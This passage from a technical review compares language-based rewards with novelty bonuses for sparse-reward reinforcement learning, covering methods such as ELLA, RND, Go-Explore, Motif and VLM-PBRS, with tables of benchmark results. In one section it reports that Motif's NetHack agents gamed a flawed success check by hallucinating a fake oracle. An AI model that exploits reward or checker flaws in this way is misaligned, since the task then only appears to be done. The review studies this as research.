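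Random errors may also do more harm in the task reward than in a shaping reward added to it. LEARN tolerated heavy noise in one task, where the noise affected a potential-based reward that the agent received on top of a correct task reward. In language-model training, wrong labels corrupt the task reward itself, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no safe level of them, with measurable losses when 20% to 30% of labels were wrong.

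A designer can also keep the language out of the reward. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025), a language model suggests the next action or subgoal, and the agent receives the suggestion as part of its observation. The task reward is unchanged, so the agent can learn when to follow or ignore a suggestion. The method raised success rates by up to 71% in relative terms, with the largest gains in the more complex environments. The agent must still reach the goal before it can learn from the task reward which suggestions to trust.

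## Does language add anything to a bonus for novelty?

A novelty bonus can also help an agent find the task's first reward, by giving it extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Like language shaping, it supplies reward where the task gives none, but it needs no annotators or instructions. If it gets an agent to the key as quickly as language shaping does, there is little reason to pay for thousands of descriptions.

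### Three ways to measure novelty

The simplest method counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives a bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit. In the corridor from the start of the report, the bonus for a square is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The agent gets a larger bonus for going on than for turning back, so each new square acts as a waypoint without anyone having to place one.

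Counting visits to each screen works badly in video games, because an object moving a few pixels makes a new screen. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead estimates how familiar a screen is. One network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network trains on the screens the agent visits to predict those numbers. Its predictions are accurate only for screens like the ones it has trained on, so the size of the second network's error can serve as the bonus.

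RIDE, the method that Mirchandani and colleagues compared with ELLA, rewards impact. It summarises the state before and after each action and rewards the agent in proportion to how much the summary changes. RIDE trains the summary to favour things the agent can affect, so opening a door should earn a larger reward than a change in the background.

### Montezuma's Revenge without instructions

Novelty bonuses and related methods have taken agents much further in Montezuma's Revenge than the early language rewards did. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) lists published scores for several of these methods alongside those of its own method, GowU. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) gives scores for its agent, Wayfarer, and for agents with no special help in exploring.

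| Agent | Help with exploration | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow and IQN | none | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | practice in a learned model of the game | 2,524 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2017 | English instructions | 3,500 |
| Human reference | – | 4,753 |
| Wayfarer, 2026 | skills it discovers itself | 5,108 |
| RND, 2018 | novelty bonus | 8,152 |
| MEME, 2022 | novelty bonus | 9,429 |
| BYOL-Hindsight, 2023 | novelty bonus | about 14,500 |
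| Go-Explore, 2021 | search from saved positions | 43,791 |
| GowU, 2026 | search from saved positions, guided by RND | 196,312 |

The agents trained on very different numbers of frames, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. Kaplan and colleagues' agent had 60 million frames and Wayfarer had 200 million, while GowU used 400 million just to find good routes. But the gap between 3,500 and 196,312 is too large to dismiss.

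Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues developed between 2019 and 2021, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It repeatedly restores one of them and explores from there, so it doesn't have to replay the whole route each time. The score in the table is for a version that uses no game-specific knowledge.

GowU does something similar with groups of simulated players. Each player picks a random action and mostly keeps to it for a few steps. When a player loses a life, the program moves it to the position of the surviving player with the highest score. Because the game seldom gives points, there are many ties, and the program uses RND to break them by choosing the player in the least familiar state. The search failed without this use of novelty.

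The search produces routes but no policy. A PPO agent then practices from positions along those routes, starting near the end and moving earlier as it improves. The routes averaged 98,249 points, and the trained policies averaged 196,312. The method needs a simulator that can return to a saved state, and a physical robot can't do that.

Wayfarer plays the game without restoring saved positions. It learns features of the screen that change slowly, such as which region the player is in, and trains skills that push each feature up or down. Reaching the first key takes about 70 ordinary decisions but only a handful of these skills. After 0.4% of its training, when the agent had seen only the first room, one skill already moved the player right and down ladders, and another moved the player left along ropes. Both worked in rooms the agent had never entered. Wayfarer learned these skills without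 language, yet they divide the game into much the same pieces as instructions such as "Climb down the ladder".

Researchers have tested recent language-model agents on less of the game. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only the first room, where the key and the door together give 400 points, although a player has to visit at least 15 rooms to finish the first level. Mind-Studio didn't complete all of its subgoals.

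*TextAtari* (2025) tested three small language models on Atari games converted to text. They scored below 10% of human level in more than 90% of the scenarios. Giving them game manuals and expert demonstrations as text more than doubled their performance on average. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

### What the short tasks leave open

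These scores make a win over plain PPO less impressive. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, Huang and colleagues' accurate language reward greatly improved plain PPO but worsened PPO with RND, so an experiment with plain PPO as the only baseline would have made language seem essential.

LEARN was compared only with that baseline on its 15 tasks. RND might not have matched LEARN there, because a novelty bonus can take a long time to help. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), RND needed 50 million steps to make real progress in the game, and a newer bonus, which rewards improvement in the agent's predictions, needed 20 million. LEARN's agents trained for 500,000 steps. Their goals were much closer, so RND might have helped sooner, but only a test on the same tasks could show whether it would have matched LEARN.

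### ELLA and RIDE together

Mirchandani and colleagues ran such a test in an appendix to *ELLA*. They adapted RIDE to PPO and didn't give its reward model the instruction. They also trained agents on the sum of the ELLA and RIDE rewards.

In Sequence-Maze, ELLA and RIDE each made learning faster, and adding their rewards together made it faster still. In Unlock-Maze, the combination did not significantly beat either method alone, and the results in PutNext-Room were similar.

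One possible reason is that the two bonuses overlap in some tasks. In Unlock-Maze, ELLA rewards the agent for picking up a key, and RIDE probably does too, because having the key changes what the agent can do. In Sequence-Maze, ELLA rewards only going to objects, so only RIDE rewards picking them up and opening doors. Overlap doesn't explain the result in PutNext-Room, where ELLA also rewards only going to objects. Perhaps a second bonus can't speed up learning as much in a single small room.

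The evidence is thin. RIDE's performance depended heavily on the size of its bonus, and its curves have no stated spread across runs. ELLA's method for choosing a safe bonus assumes that the only other reward is the sparse task reward. That no longer holds once RIDE is added, so the researchers had to find the right balance by trial and error.

### Using descriptions to decide what is new

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses language to change what counts as new, rather than adding a separate language reward to the novelty bonus. In the paper's example, an agent in the kitchen of a large house has to make an omelette. A bonus for new states sends it through every room, when it should stay in the kitchen and use the stove. Two kitchens may also count as different states because their appliances are different colours, even though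 a description such as "you are in a kitchen" would be the same for both.

Their agents have no instruction to follow, but the environment gives them a short message when something happens, such as "open the red door" or "you kill the minotaur!" The messages are always true but mostly irrelevant. The grid-world tasks have 652 possible messages, and an agent needs only 6 to 12 of them to succeed.

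Agents given a fixed reward for every message did worse than agents with no bonus. They kept collecting the easiest messages, for instance by walking into the nearest wall. Mu and colleagues argue that LEARN and ELLA would reduce to roughly this reward in their tasks, because there is no instruction to show which messages matter. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ELLA, which has safeguards against collecting bonuses in this way. Still, the result suggests that rewarding every subtask indiscriminately can be harmful.

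### L-NovelD

Mu and colleagues built language into two existing exploration methods. NovelD rewards an agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one:

bonus = max(N(now) − αN(before), 0)

RND measures N, the novelty of a state, and α sets how much of the previous state's novelty to subtract. The agent gets the bonus only on its first visit to a state in each episode. With α = 1, moving from a state with novelty 0.2 to one with novelty 0.7 earns 0.5. Moving back earns nothing, and neither does repeating the move in the same episode.

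L-NovelD adds a similar bonus for the messages, computed with a separate RND network that takes the text as input. The bonus shrinks to almost nothing for a message that the agent has seen thousands of times, such as "it's a wall", but stays large for a rare one.

The original bonus for new states remains, because an agent may have to travel a long way between messages. Mu and colleagues found that adding a bonus for new messages helped, but performance fell across the tasks when they removed the state bonus and rewarded only new messages.

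### L-AMIGo

AMIGo trains two networks, a teacher that sets goals and a student that gets a reward of 1 for reaching them. In the original version, each goal is a position on the map. The teacher earns 0.7 when the student takes at least a threshold number of steps to reach the goal, and loses 0.3 when the student reaches it sooner or not at all. In the grid worlds, the threshold starts at 7 and rises by one whenever the student reaches ten goals in a row, so the teacher has to keep finding harder goals that are still possible.

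In L-AMIGo, each goal is a message that the student has encountered before. To avoid impossible goals, such as going to a red door when there isn't one, the teacher combines its own preferences with a second network's estimate of whether each goal is achievable from the starting state.

In one task, the student had to fetch a ball from a locked room. The teacher first set the goal of opening any door, then opening doors of particular colours, then picking up the key, and finally picking up the ball. Nobody had written this sequence down, whereas a pointer would need a similar list in advance.

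### How much did the messages help?

Mu and colleagues trained each agent five times on 13 tasks. Six were MiniGrid tasks with balls behind locked doors. The other seven came from MiniHack, which is based on the dungeon game NetHack and includes fighting and using tools. In the Wand of Death tasks, the agent must find a wand, pick it up, choose to use it and aim it at a minotaur.

The table gives the final task reward, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

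| Task | AMIGo | L-AMIGo | NovelD | L-NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room, small map | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Locked room, large map | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Bridging a river with boulders | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Wand of Death, medium | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Wand of Death, hard | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Four rooms with lava and monsters | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
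| All 13 tasks | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Overall, language raised AMIGo's result by 47% and NovelD's by 85%, and both gains were statistically significant. Results for single tasks are less certain. In the hard Wand of Death task, for example, the 95% interval for L-AMIGo runs from 0.00 to 0.90.

L-NovelD's advantage over NovelD grew with the size of the locked-room map. A larger map has many more states to explore, but the number of possible messages stays about the same. On the largest map, however, AMIGo did almost as well without language as L-AMIGo did with it.

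Part of the improvement came from information that the ordinary agents lacked, because their policies didn't receive the messages in MiniGrid. When Mu and colleagues gave every MiniGrid policy the messages as input, the overall gains fell to 23% for AMIGo and 46% for NovelD, about half the original figures. The MiniHack agents all received the messages from the start, so those tasks give cleaner evidence that rewarding new messages helps.

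### Do the words matter?

The messages could help simply because they sort thousands of states into a few groups. To test this, Mu and colleagues replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" became 1 and "go to the blue door" became 2. L-NovelD did about as well as before. It only checks whether a message is new, and a number works just as well for that.

L-AMIGo scored 0.20 higher with words than with numbers. With numbers, it would have scored about 0.64, not far above AMIGo's 0.57, so most of its gain over AMIGo seems to depend on the words. This makes sense for a student that has to carry out the goals, because learning to go to a yellow door should help it go to a red one. Mu and colleagues, however, conclude that language helps in these tasks mainly by grouping the states.

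Both methods had an advantage over the learned reward models in earlier experiments because their descriptions came from the environment and were never false. In MiniGrid, a program reported each completed action. In MiniHack, the game's designers had chosen which events would produce a message. The agents therefore started with a fairly good list of events that might matter, though most were irrelevant to any one task.

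Mu and colleagues still had to clean up the messages. NetHack treats "2 flint stones" and "3 flint stones" as different messages, so an agent could have earned a bonus for each new quantity. They replaced the numbers with a single symbol, removed random names and capped the list at 100 messages per environment. L-AMIGo would also treat "approach the door" and "go to the door" as separate goals. A person or model describing real scenes would produce many such variations, along with some false descriptions.

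### When each kind of help has the advantage

A novelty bonus without language is easiest to justify when the agent spends a long time in the same environment, especially in a simulator that can restore saved states. It leaves the agent free to find a better route than a person would describe. Language descriptions become useful when the agent can see many things but few of them matter, provided that something can report events reliably. They let the agent ignore most of what it sees without telling it how to do the task.

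Instructions matter more when the goal changes between episodes. In BabyAI, the same room could come with an instruction to move the red ball or to open the yellow door, and a bonus that doesn't depend on the instruction can't guide the agent to the right task. Instructions can also call for behaviour that a novelty bonus hardly rewards, such as waiting for a laser gate to switch off. They may also reduce the training needed on tasks that a novelty bonus would eventually solve, since BiMI's language reward helped DEIR's agents in the early stages of Montezuma's Revenge.

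## Can a pretrained model replace the human-labelled data?

The early methods needed new data for every environment. For example, LEARN used 6,870 written descriptions and ELLA used 15,000 completed subtasks. Their networks learned the meanings of words such as "ladder" or "button" mostly from that data. A large pretrained model has already learned many such meanings from text and images, so a designer can write a goal in one line and ask the model which of two situations is closer to that goal.

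Using a pretrained model removes most of the labelling but not all of the human work. A model that reads only text, for example, needs something to describe the game to it. A pretrained model may also be wrong more often than a classifier trained for the task, so the form of the reward matters even more.

### Goals from a language model

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM, an early method that uses a language model to choose what the agent should try. At each step in Crafter, a program describes in words what the agent can see. The language model takes this description and a list of verbs and suggests goals, such as chopping a tree when one is in view. After the agent acts, another program describes what changed. A text encoder turns this second description and the goals into vectors, and the agent's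 reward is the highest cosine similarity between the description and any goal, provided it passes a threshold. Each goal earns a reward only once per episode.

The researchers trained agents without any task reward and counted how many of Crafter's achievements they unlocked. ELLM's agents averaged about 6 per episode. Agents with RND or either of two other novelty rewards averaged fewer than 3, and agents rewarded for a hand-made list of sensible goals reached 9. The researchers had replaced Crafter's all-purpose "do" action with specific verb-noun pairs, including useless ones such as "eat zombie". This gave the language model more bad actions to rule out, so ELLM's lead over the novelty rewards would probably be smaller in the ordinary game.

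About 65% of the goals the language model suggested were sensible and achievable. Most of the others didn't suit the situation or made little sense. Omissions could also permanently hinder learning. For example, the model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent never received a reward for learning to make one.

In Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot tidies misplaced objects, success also depended on the language model's knowledge. The model recognised 86% to 88% of the correct places for objects in the first two rooms, but only 50% and 67% in the other two. Agents tidied the first two rooms much more successfully.

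ELLM got its descriptions from the simulator. Du and colleagues also trained a captioning model for Crafter on 847 human and 900 synthetic labels. With its captions, the agent was often rewarded for achievements that hadn't happened. Performance fell but remained fairly good. The outcome was worse in Huang and colleagues' later test of an ELLM-style reward, which used images and a fixed list of instructions.

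### Preferences over messages in NetHack

Judging an event is often easier than proposing a good goal. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) therefore asked a language model which of two NetHack messages suggested better progress. NetHack prints a message on 10% to 20% of its screens, so *Motif* didn't need a captioner. In one comparison, the model chose a message mentioning a staircase over "It's solid stone."

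The language model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, compared 500,000 pairs of messages. A much smaller network then learned to score messages to match these choices, and the agent's reward came from its scores. The program set the lower half of the scores to zero and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode. A second "The door opens." therefore earned an eighth as much as the first.

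The group ran each agent ten times. Two of the tasks gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents with only the task reward and agents with RND never succeeded at either, while Motif's agents made substantial progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster but RND finished higher. The language model's choices mattered, because a version of Motif that valued every message equally wasn't competitive.

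The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Motif's agents succeeded about 30% of the time, while no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. Yet Motif's agents almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, then killed and ate it, which made them hallucinate. Hallucinating players see monsters as other characters, and the program that checked for success accepted a monster that looked like the oracle.

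Potential-based shaping wouldn't have ruled this out, because the flaw was in the task reward, which counted an imaginary oracle as a real one. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the trick, so Motif's reward seems to have given them the skills to exploit the flaw. When Klissarov and colleagues required that the agent not be hallucinating, it still succeeded, but less often. Agents trained with a reworded prompt that meant almost the same thing learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle.

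### From a comparison to a shaping reward

VLM-PBRS, the image-comparison method that Müller and Kudenko introduced in June 2026, doesn't need captions. It uses its scores as a potential, whereas ELLM and Motif use theirs directly as rewards.

A person supplies a goal such as "Open a drawer." The agent explores for 10,000 steps without guidance. Then, every 4,000 steps, the program picks 20 random pairs from the images collected so far and sends them to a small vision-language model. For each pair, the model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then picks the one closer to the goal or answers that there is no difference. Over a million training steps, this comes to roughly 5,000 comparisons, fewer than the descriptions people wrote for LEARN.

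A network then learns a score r for each image. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that image B is better than image A:

P(B better than A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training adjusts the scores to give the vision-language model's answers a high probability. The program then squashes each score into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.9:

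Φ = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−r))

The program sets Φ to zero in terminal states, and the factor of 0.9 keeps it below the goal reward elsewhere.

Suppose image A shows the robot's hand far from the drawer, image B shows it at the handle, and the network currently gives them scores of −0.5 and 1.0. The formula gives a probability of 0.82 that B is better. If the vision-language model chose B, the training penalty is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If it chose A, the penalty is 1.70, and training pulls the scores together much more strongly. The current scores give A a potential of 0.340 and B a potential of 0.658, so with γ = 0.99 the shaping rewards are:

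| Movement | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 0.99 × 0.658 − 0.340 | +0.312 |
| From B back to A | 0.99 × 0.340 − 0.658 | −0.322 |
| Staying at B | 0.99 × 0.658 − 0.658 | −0.007 |

A real robot takes many steps to get from A to B, and each step earns part of the total reward. The vision-language model labels only which image is better, not by how much, so the network has to infer the distances between states from many comparisons.

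### The same signal in two forms

The most informative experiment compares VLM-PBRS with RL-VLM-F, the 2024 method it builds on. RL-VLM-F learns a score from the same kind of comparisons but uses it directly as the reward. An agent that waits at the drawer handle can therefore receive that reward on every step, whereas VLM-PBRS slightly penalizes waiting. Müller and Kudenko added the task reward to RL-VLM-F's score so that both methods had access to the same information.

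The experiments used four tasks from Meta-World and three from Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm works among many distracting objects. The task reward was 1 on every step with the object in its goal position and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse until the first success, but afterwards an agent can keep collecting it until the episode ends. The agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores and reuses past experience. Each method had five runs per task.

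To measure label accuracy, the researchers took 100 images per task from expert runs and had the vision-language model compare every pair in both orders.

| Task | Correct labels | Potential-based shaping | Score added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59.4% | better than no shaping | impaired learning |
| Open window | 54.7% | better than no shaping | similar improvement |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | slightly better | less reliable |
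| Open door | 48.5% | slightly better | less reliable |
| Open microwave | 75.3% | better than no shaping | similar improvement |
| Turn burner knob | 70.2% | better than no shaping | impaired learning |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | better than no shaping | impaired learning |

On the button task, VLM-PBRS even beat the hand-written dense reward, which used exact positions from the simulator. In the two Meta-World tasks with better labels, its agents approached the best policy within 200,000 steps. Learning in Franka Kitchen was slower and less reliable.

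The share of correct labels doesn't predict where the direct reward did harm. The reward helped on the window task, where 55% of the labels were correct, and hurt on the burner task, where 70% were. The harm probably depends on which states the network overrates. *MARVL* (2026) plots a vision-language reward along a perfect button press and finds it misaligned with progress. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that vision-language models aren't trained to give smooth, calibrated scores from one robot position to the next, so small inconsistencies can steer exploration the wrong way. *Beyond Pixels* instead learns a potential from a few demonstrations.

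Müller and Kudenko attribute RL-VLM-F's failures to labelling errors that reward the wrong behaviour. Their settings suggest a more specific explanation. They list a sigmoid output for both methods' networks, which would keep RL-VLM-F's score between 0 and 1. Holding the button down would then earn at least 1 per step, while waiting anywhere else would earn at most 1. If so, the agents probably failed because they settled in a high-scoring position before ever pressing the button and had little reason to leave.

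The comparison is good evidence for the potential-based form, but it used only five runs per task, and the researchers report averages and standard errors without significance tests. Performance without shaping also varied widely, because some runs found the goal by chance and then learned quickly, while many never found it. A novelty bonus might also have helped some of those runs find the goal, but the experiments didn't include one.

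### How labels near 50% can carry information

An accuracy of 59% sounds too low to be useful. Always choosing the second image would score 49.5%, since "no difference" is the right answer only when an image is compared with itself. On the Meta-World tasks, the vision-language model nearly did this, choosing the second image at least 80% of the time.

This bias does less damage than the accuracy suggests. If the model chooses the second image in both orders of a pair, the two labels contradict each other and roughly cancel in training. Assuming the model otherwise picks the same image in both orders, the published counts for the button task imply that it did so for about 38% of pairs, and that about three-quarters of those choices were right.

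On the drawer and door tasks, the labels were no better than guessing. Müller and Kudenko suspect that the bright green drawer and the black door with its odd handle looked unlike anything in the model's training images. A still image also doesn't show how the robot moved. *VARP* (2025) draws the path of the robot's hand onto the final image, which improved the accuracy of such comparisons on Meta-World by about 15% to 20%.

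The Franka Kitchen labels were more accurate, but they came from a different vision-language model and a more detailed prompt. The researchers told the model to compare the state of the target object first and then the distance from the robot's hand, which was the same rule they used to decide which labels were correct. They had also rewritten two of the goals to specify which knob or switch to use. These tasks therefore needed more human guidance than one short sentence, though still far less than thousands of labelled examples.

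### Why did wrong labels help?

Müller and Kudenko tested deliberately wrong labels on the door task, with 20 agents at each level of accuracy. Agents generally learned faster with more accurate labels, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upwards. But agents with shaping eventually beat those without it at every level, including 0%, where the potential rises as the robot moves away from the handle or closes the door.

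Policy invariance explains why the wrong labels didn't ruin the final policy. The labels also hardly matter after a few successes, because the task reward is much larger than the shaping rewards. An agent that opens the door by step 100 and holds it open until step 500 collects a discounted task reward of about 36, while the shaping rewards for a whole episode add up to at most 0.9 in magnitude if the final potential is zero.

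It is harder to explain why the wrong labels worked better than no shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the agent explored more efficiently, which could be due to the small penalty for any step that leaves the potential unchanged. If the agent's value estimates start near zero, the penalty lowers the estimates for actions it has tried, so it keeps trying new ones. This would happen whether the labels were right or wrong.

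A constant potential would test this explanation, because it would penalize the agent at every step without giving it any information about the goal. If agents with a constant potential also beat those without shaping, then part of VLM-PBRS's gain on the other tasks would not come from language. The slight improvements on the drawer and door tasks, where the real labels were no better than guessing, make this a serious possibility.

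### Reward-Zero

Asking a vision-language model to describe or compare images is slow. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, published in March, used CLIP to compare each image directly with a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". This takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 2 seconds for a model that writes a caption first. Their potential is

Φ = 0.7 × similarity(image, goal) − 0.3 × similarity(image, first image)

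The second term lowers the potential of images that look like the start of the episode, which encourages the robot to change the scene.

The reward built from this potential isn't potential-based. It starts with either Φ itself or the change in Φ without the discount, and then adds a completion bonus:

bonus = β × (1 + increase in Φ) / (1 + e^(−10(Φ − 0.7)))

At Φ = 0.7, the fraction without the progress term is one half. With β = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, an agent that stays there earns a bonus of 0.05 per step. It could therefore benefit from stopping just short of the goal, since nothing later cancels the bonus.

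Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the potential rises as a task progresses. They took four images from each of six successful robot episodes, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The reward was positive for 13 of the 18 steps from one image to the next, compared with 12 for the best captioning methods. The potential rose at every step in only two of the six episodes. It performed worst on small objects, such as a peg about 7 pixels wide in the image that CLIP receives.

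The second term of the formula also helps Reward-Zero on this test. The first image is compared with itself, so it gets the largest possible deduction, and almost any visible change raises the potential. This helps on the first step of every episode, and on a separate test in which the reward had to be positive for a jump from 0% to 100%. Reward-Zero passed that test in all six episodes, but the reward might also have been positive if the robot had knocked the drawer off its rails.

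Agents trained with Reward-Zero learned faster and more steadily than agents trained with PPO alone, on tasks that included walking a four-legged robot to a target. However, the PPO agents already had a hand-written dense reward. The experiment shows that CLIP can add useful information to such a reward, but it doesn't test whether Reward-Zero helps when rewards are sparse.

### Language-model potentials on sparse tasks

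Language models can also write rewards as code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies such rewards for sparse-reward tasks and states that they don't guarantee policy invariance, since they may include terms that don't cancel, such as penalties for making no progress.

Hounwanou and colleagues instead use a language model's progress score as a potential and give a proof of policy invariance. They tested this on a three-state task using four different potentials, one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the ordinary reward, and the best policy stayed the same with all four.

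However, the proof has a gap, because the score depends on the current subgoal and the formula doesn't account for the subgoal changing. Suppose picking up a key raises the score for "pick up the key" to 1. The next shaping reward subtracts the score for the new subgoal, "open the door", which might be only 0.1. The agent keeps the difference of about 0.9, much like a fixed subtask bonus. Using the new subgoal's score when the agent arrives would solve the problem. The three-state check couldn't reveal this gap because it has no changing subgoals. The group's only training runs had the shaping reward switched off, so they provide no evidence about learning speed.

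Two other methods did face truly sparse tasks. In January 2026, Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, asked a language model to list the stages of a task in order and to write a function that assigns each state to a stage. The potential at step t of an episode of at most T steps is

Φ = −(t / T) × (1 / stage)

With T = 100 and γ = 0.99, an agent at step 50 earns about +0.24 for moving from stage 1 to stage 2 and −0.005 for staying in stage 1. On two grid worlds and two mazes, agents with this reward learned faster, succeeded more often and took shorter routes than agents trained with other methods for sparse rewards. They also coped with partly wrong lists of stages.

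These agents learned entirely from recorded attempts, so the shaping reward could only help them work out which recorded moves were useful, not help them explore. As written, the potential isn't zero when an episode ends. This leaves a larger penalty in the return for slower attempts, so policy invariance isn't exact.

The other method trains language models to act in text-based environments. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tested it on household tasks in ALFWorld and science experiments in ScienceWorld, where the agent was rewarded only for finishing the task. Each task has an ordered list of milestones, built from the task description and one successful expert attempt. A pretrained model, with no further training, reads the agent's history and decides which milestone the agent has reached. Each milestone has a fixed potential.

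The model that supplied the potentials chose the right milestone in 87% of test cases in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld. When asked which of two histories showed more progress, it was right 93% of the time in ALFWorld and 95% in ScienceWorld. These comparisons were far more accurate than the image comparisons in VLM-PBRS. The model was larger, and it could read what the agent had done in a text history instead of inferring progress from pixels. The ALFWorld test also excluded pairs with nearly equal progress.

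Adding these potentials raised the average success rate over three runs in all six combinations of agent and environment, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest gain was from 66.4% to 74.7%. The baseline was GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and, in this version, gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave up policy invariance. They calculate the shaping reward with the usual discount γ, but use a smaller discount, γρ, when they add up future rewards. If ρ is 0.9, for example, a loss ten steps after a gain counts about 35% as much as it would with the usual discount. An agent can therefore get credit for progress it later undoes. The method also gives each action its own credit, which the baseline doesn't do, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the language model's judgements.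 Setting ρ to 1 would make later losses cancel earlier gains again, and show whether giving up policy invariance helped.
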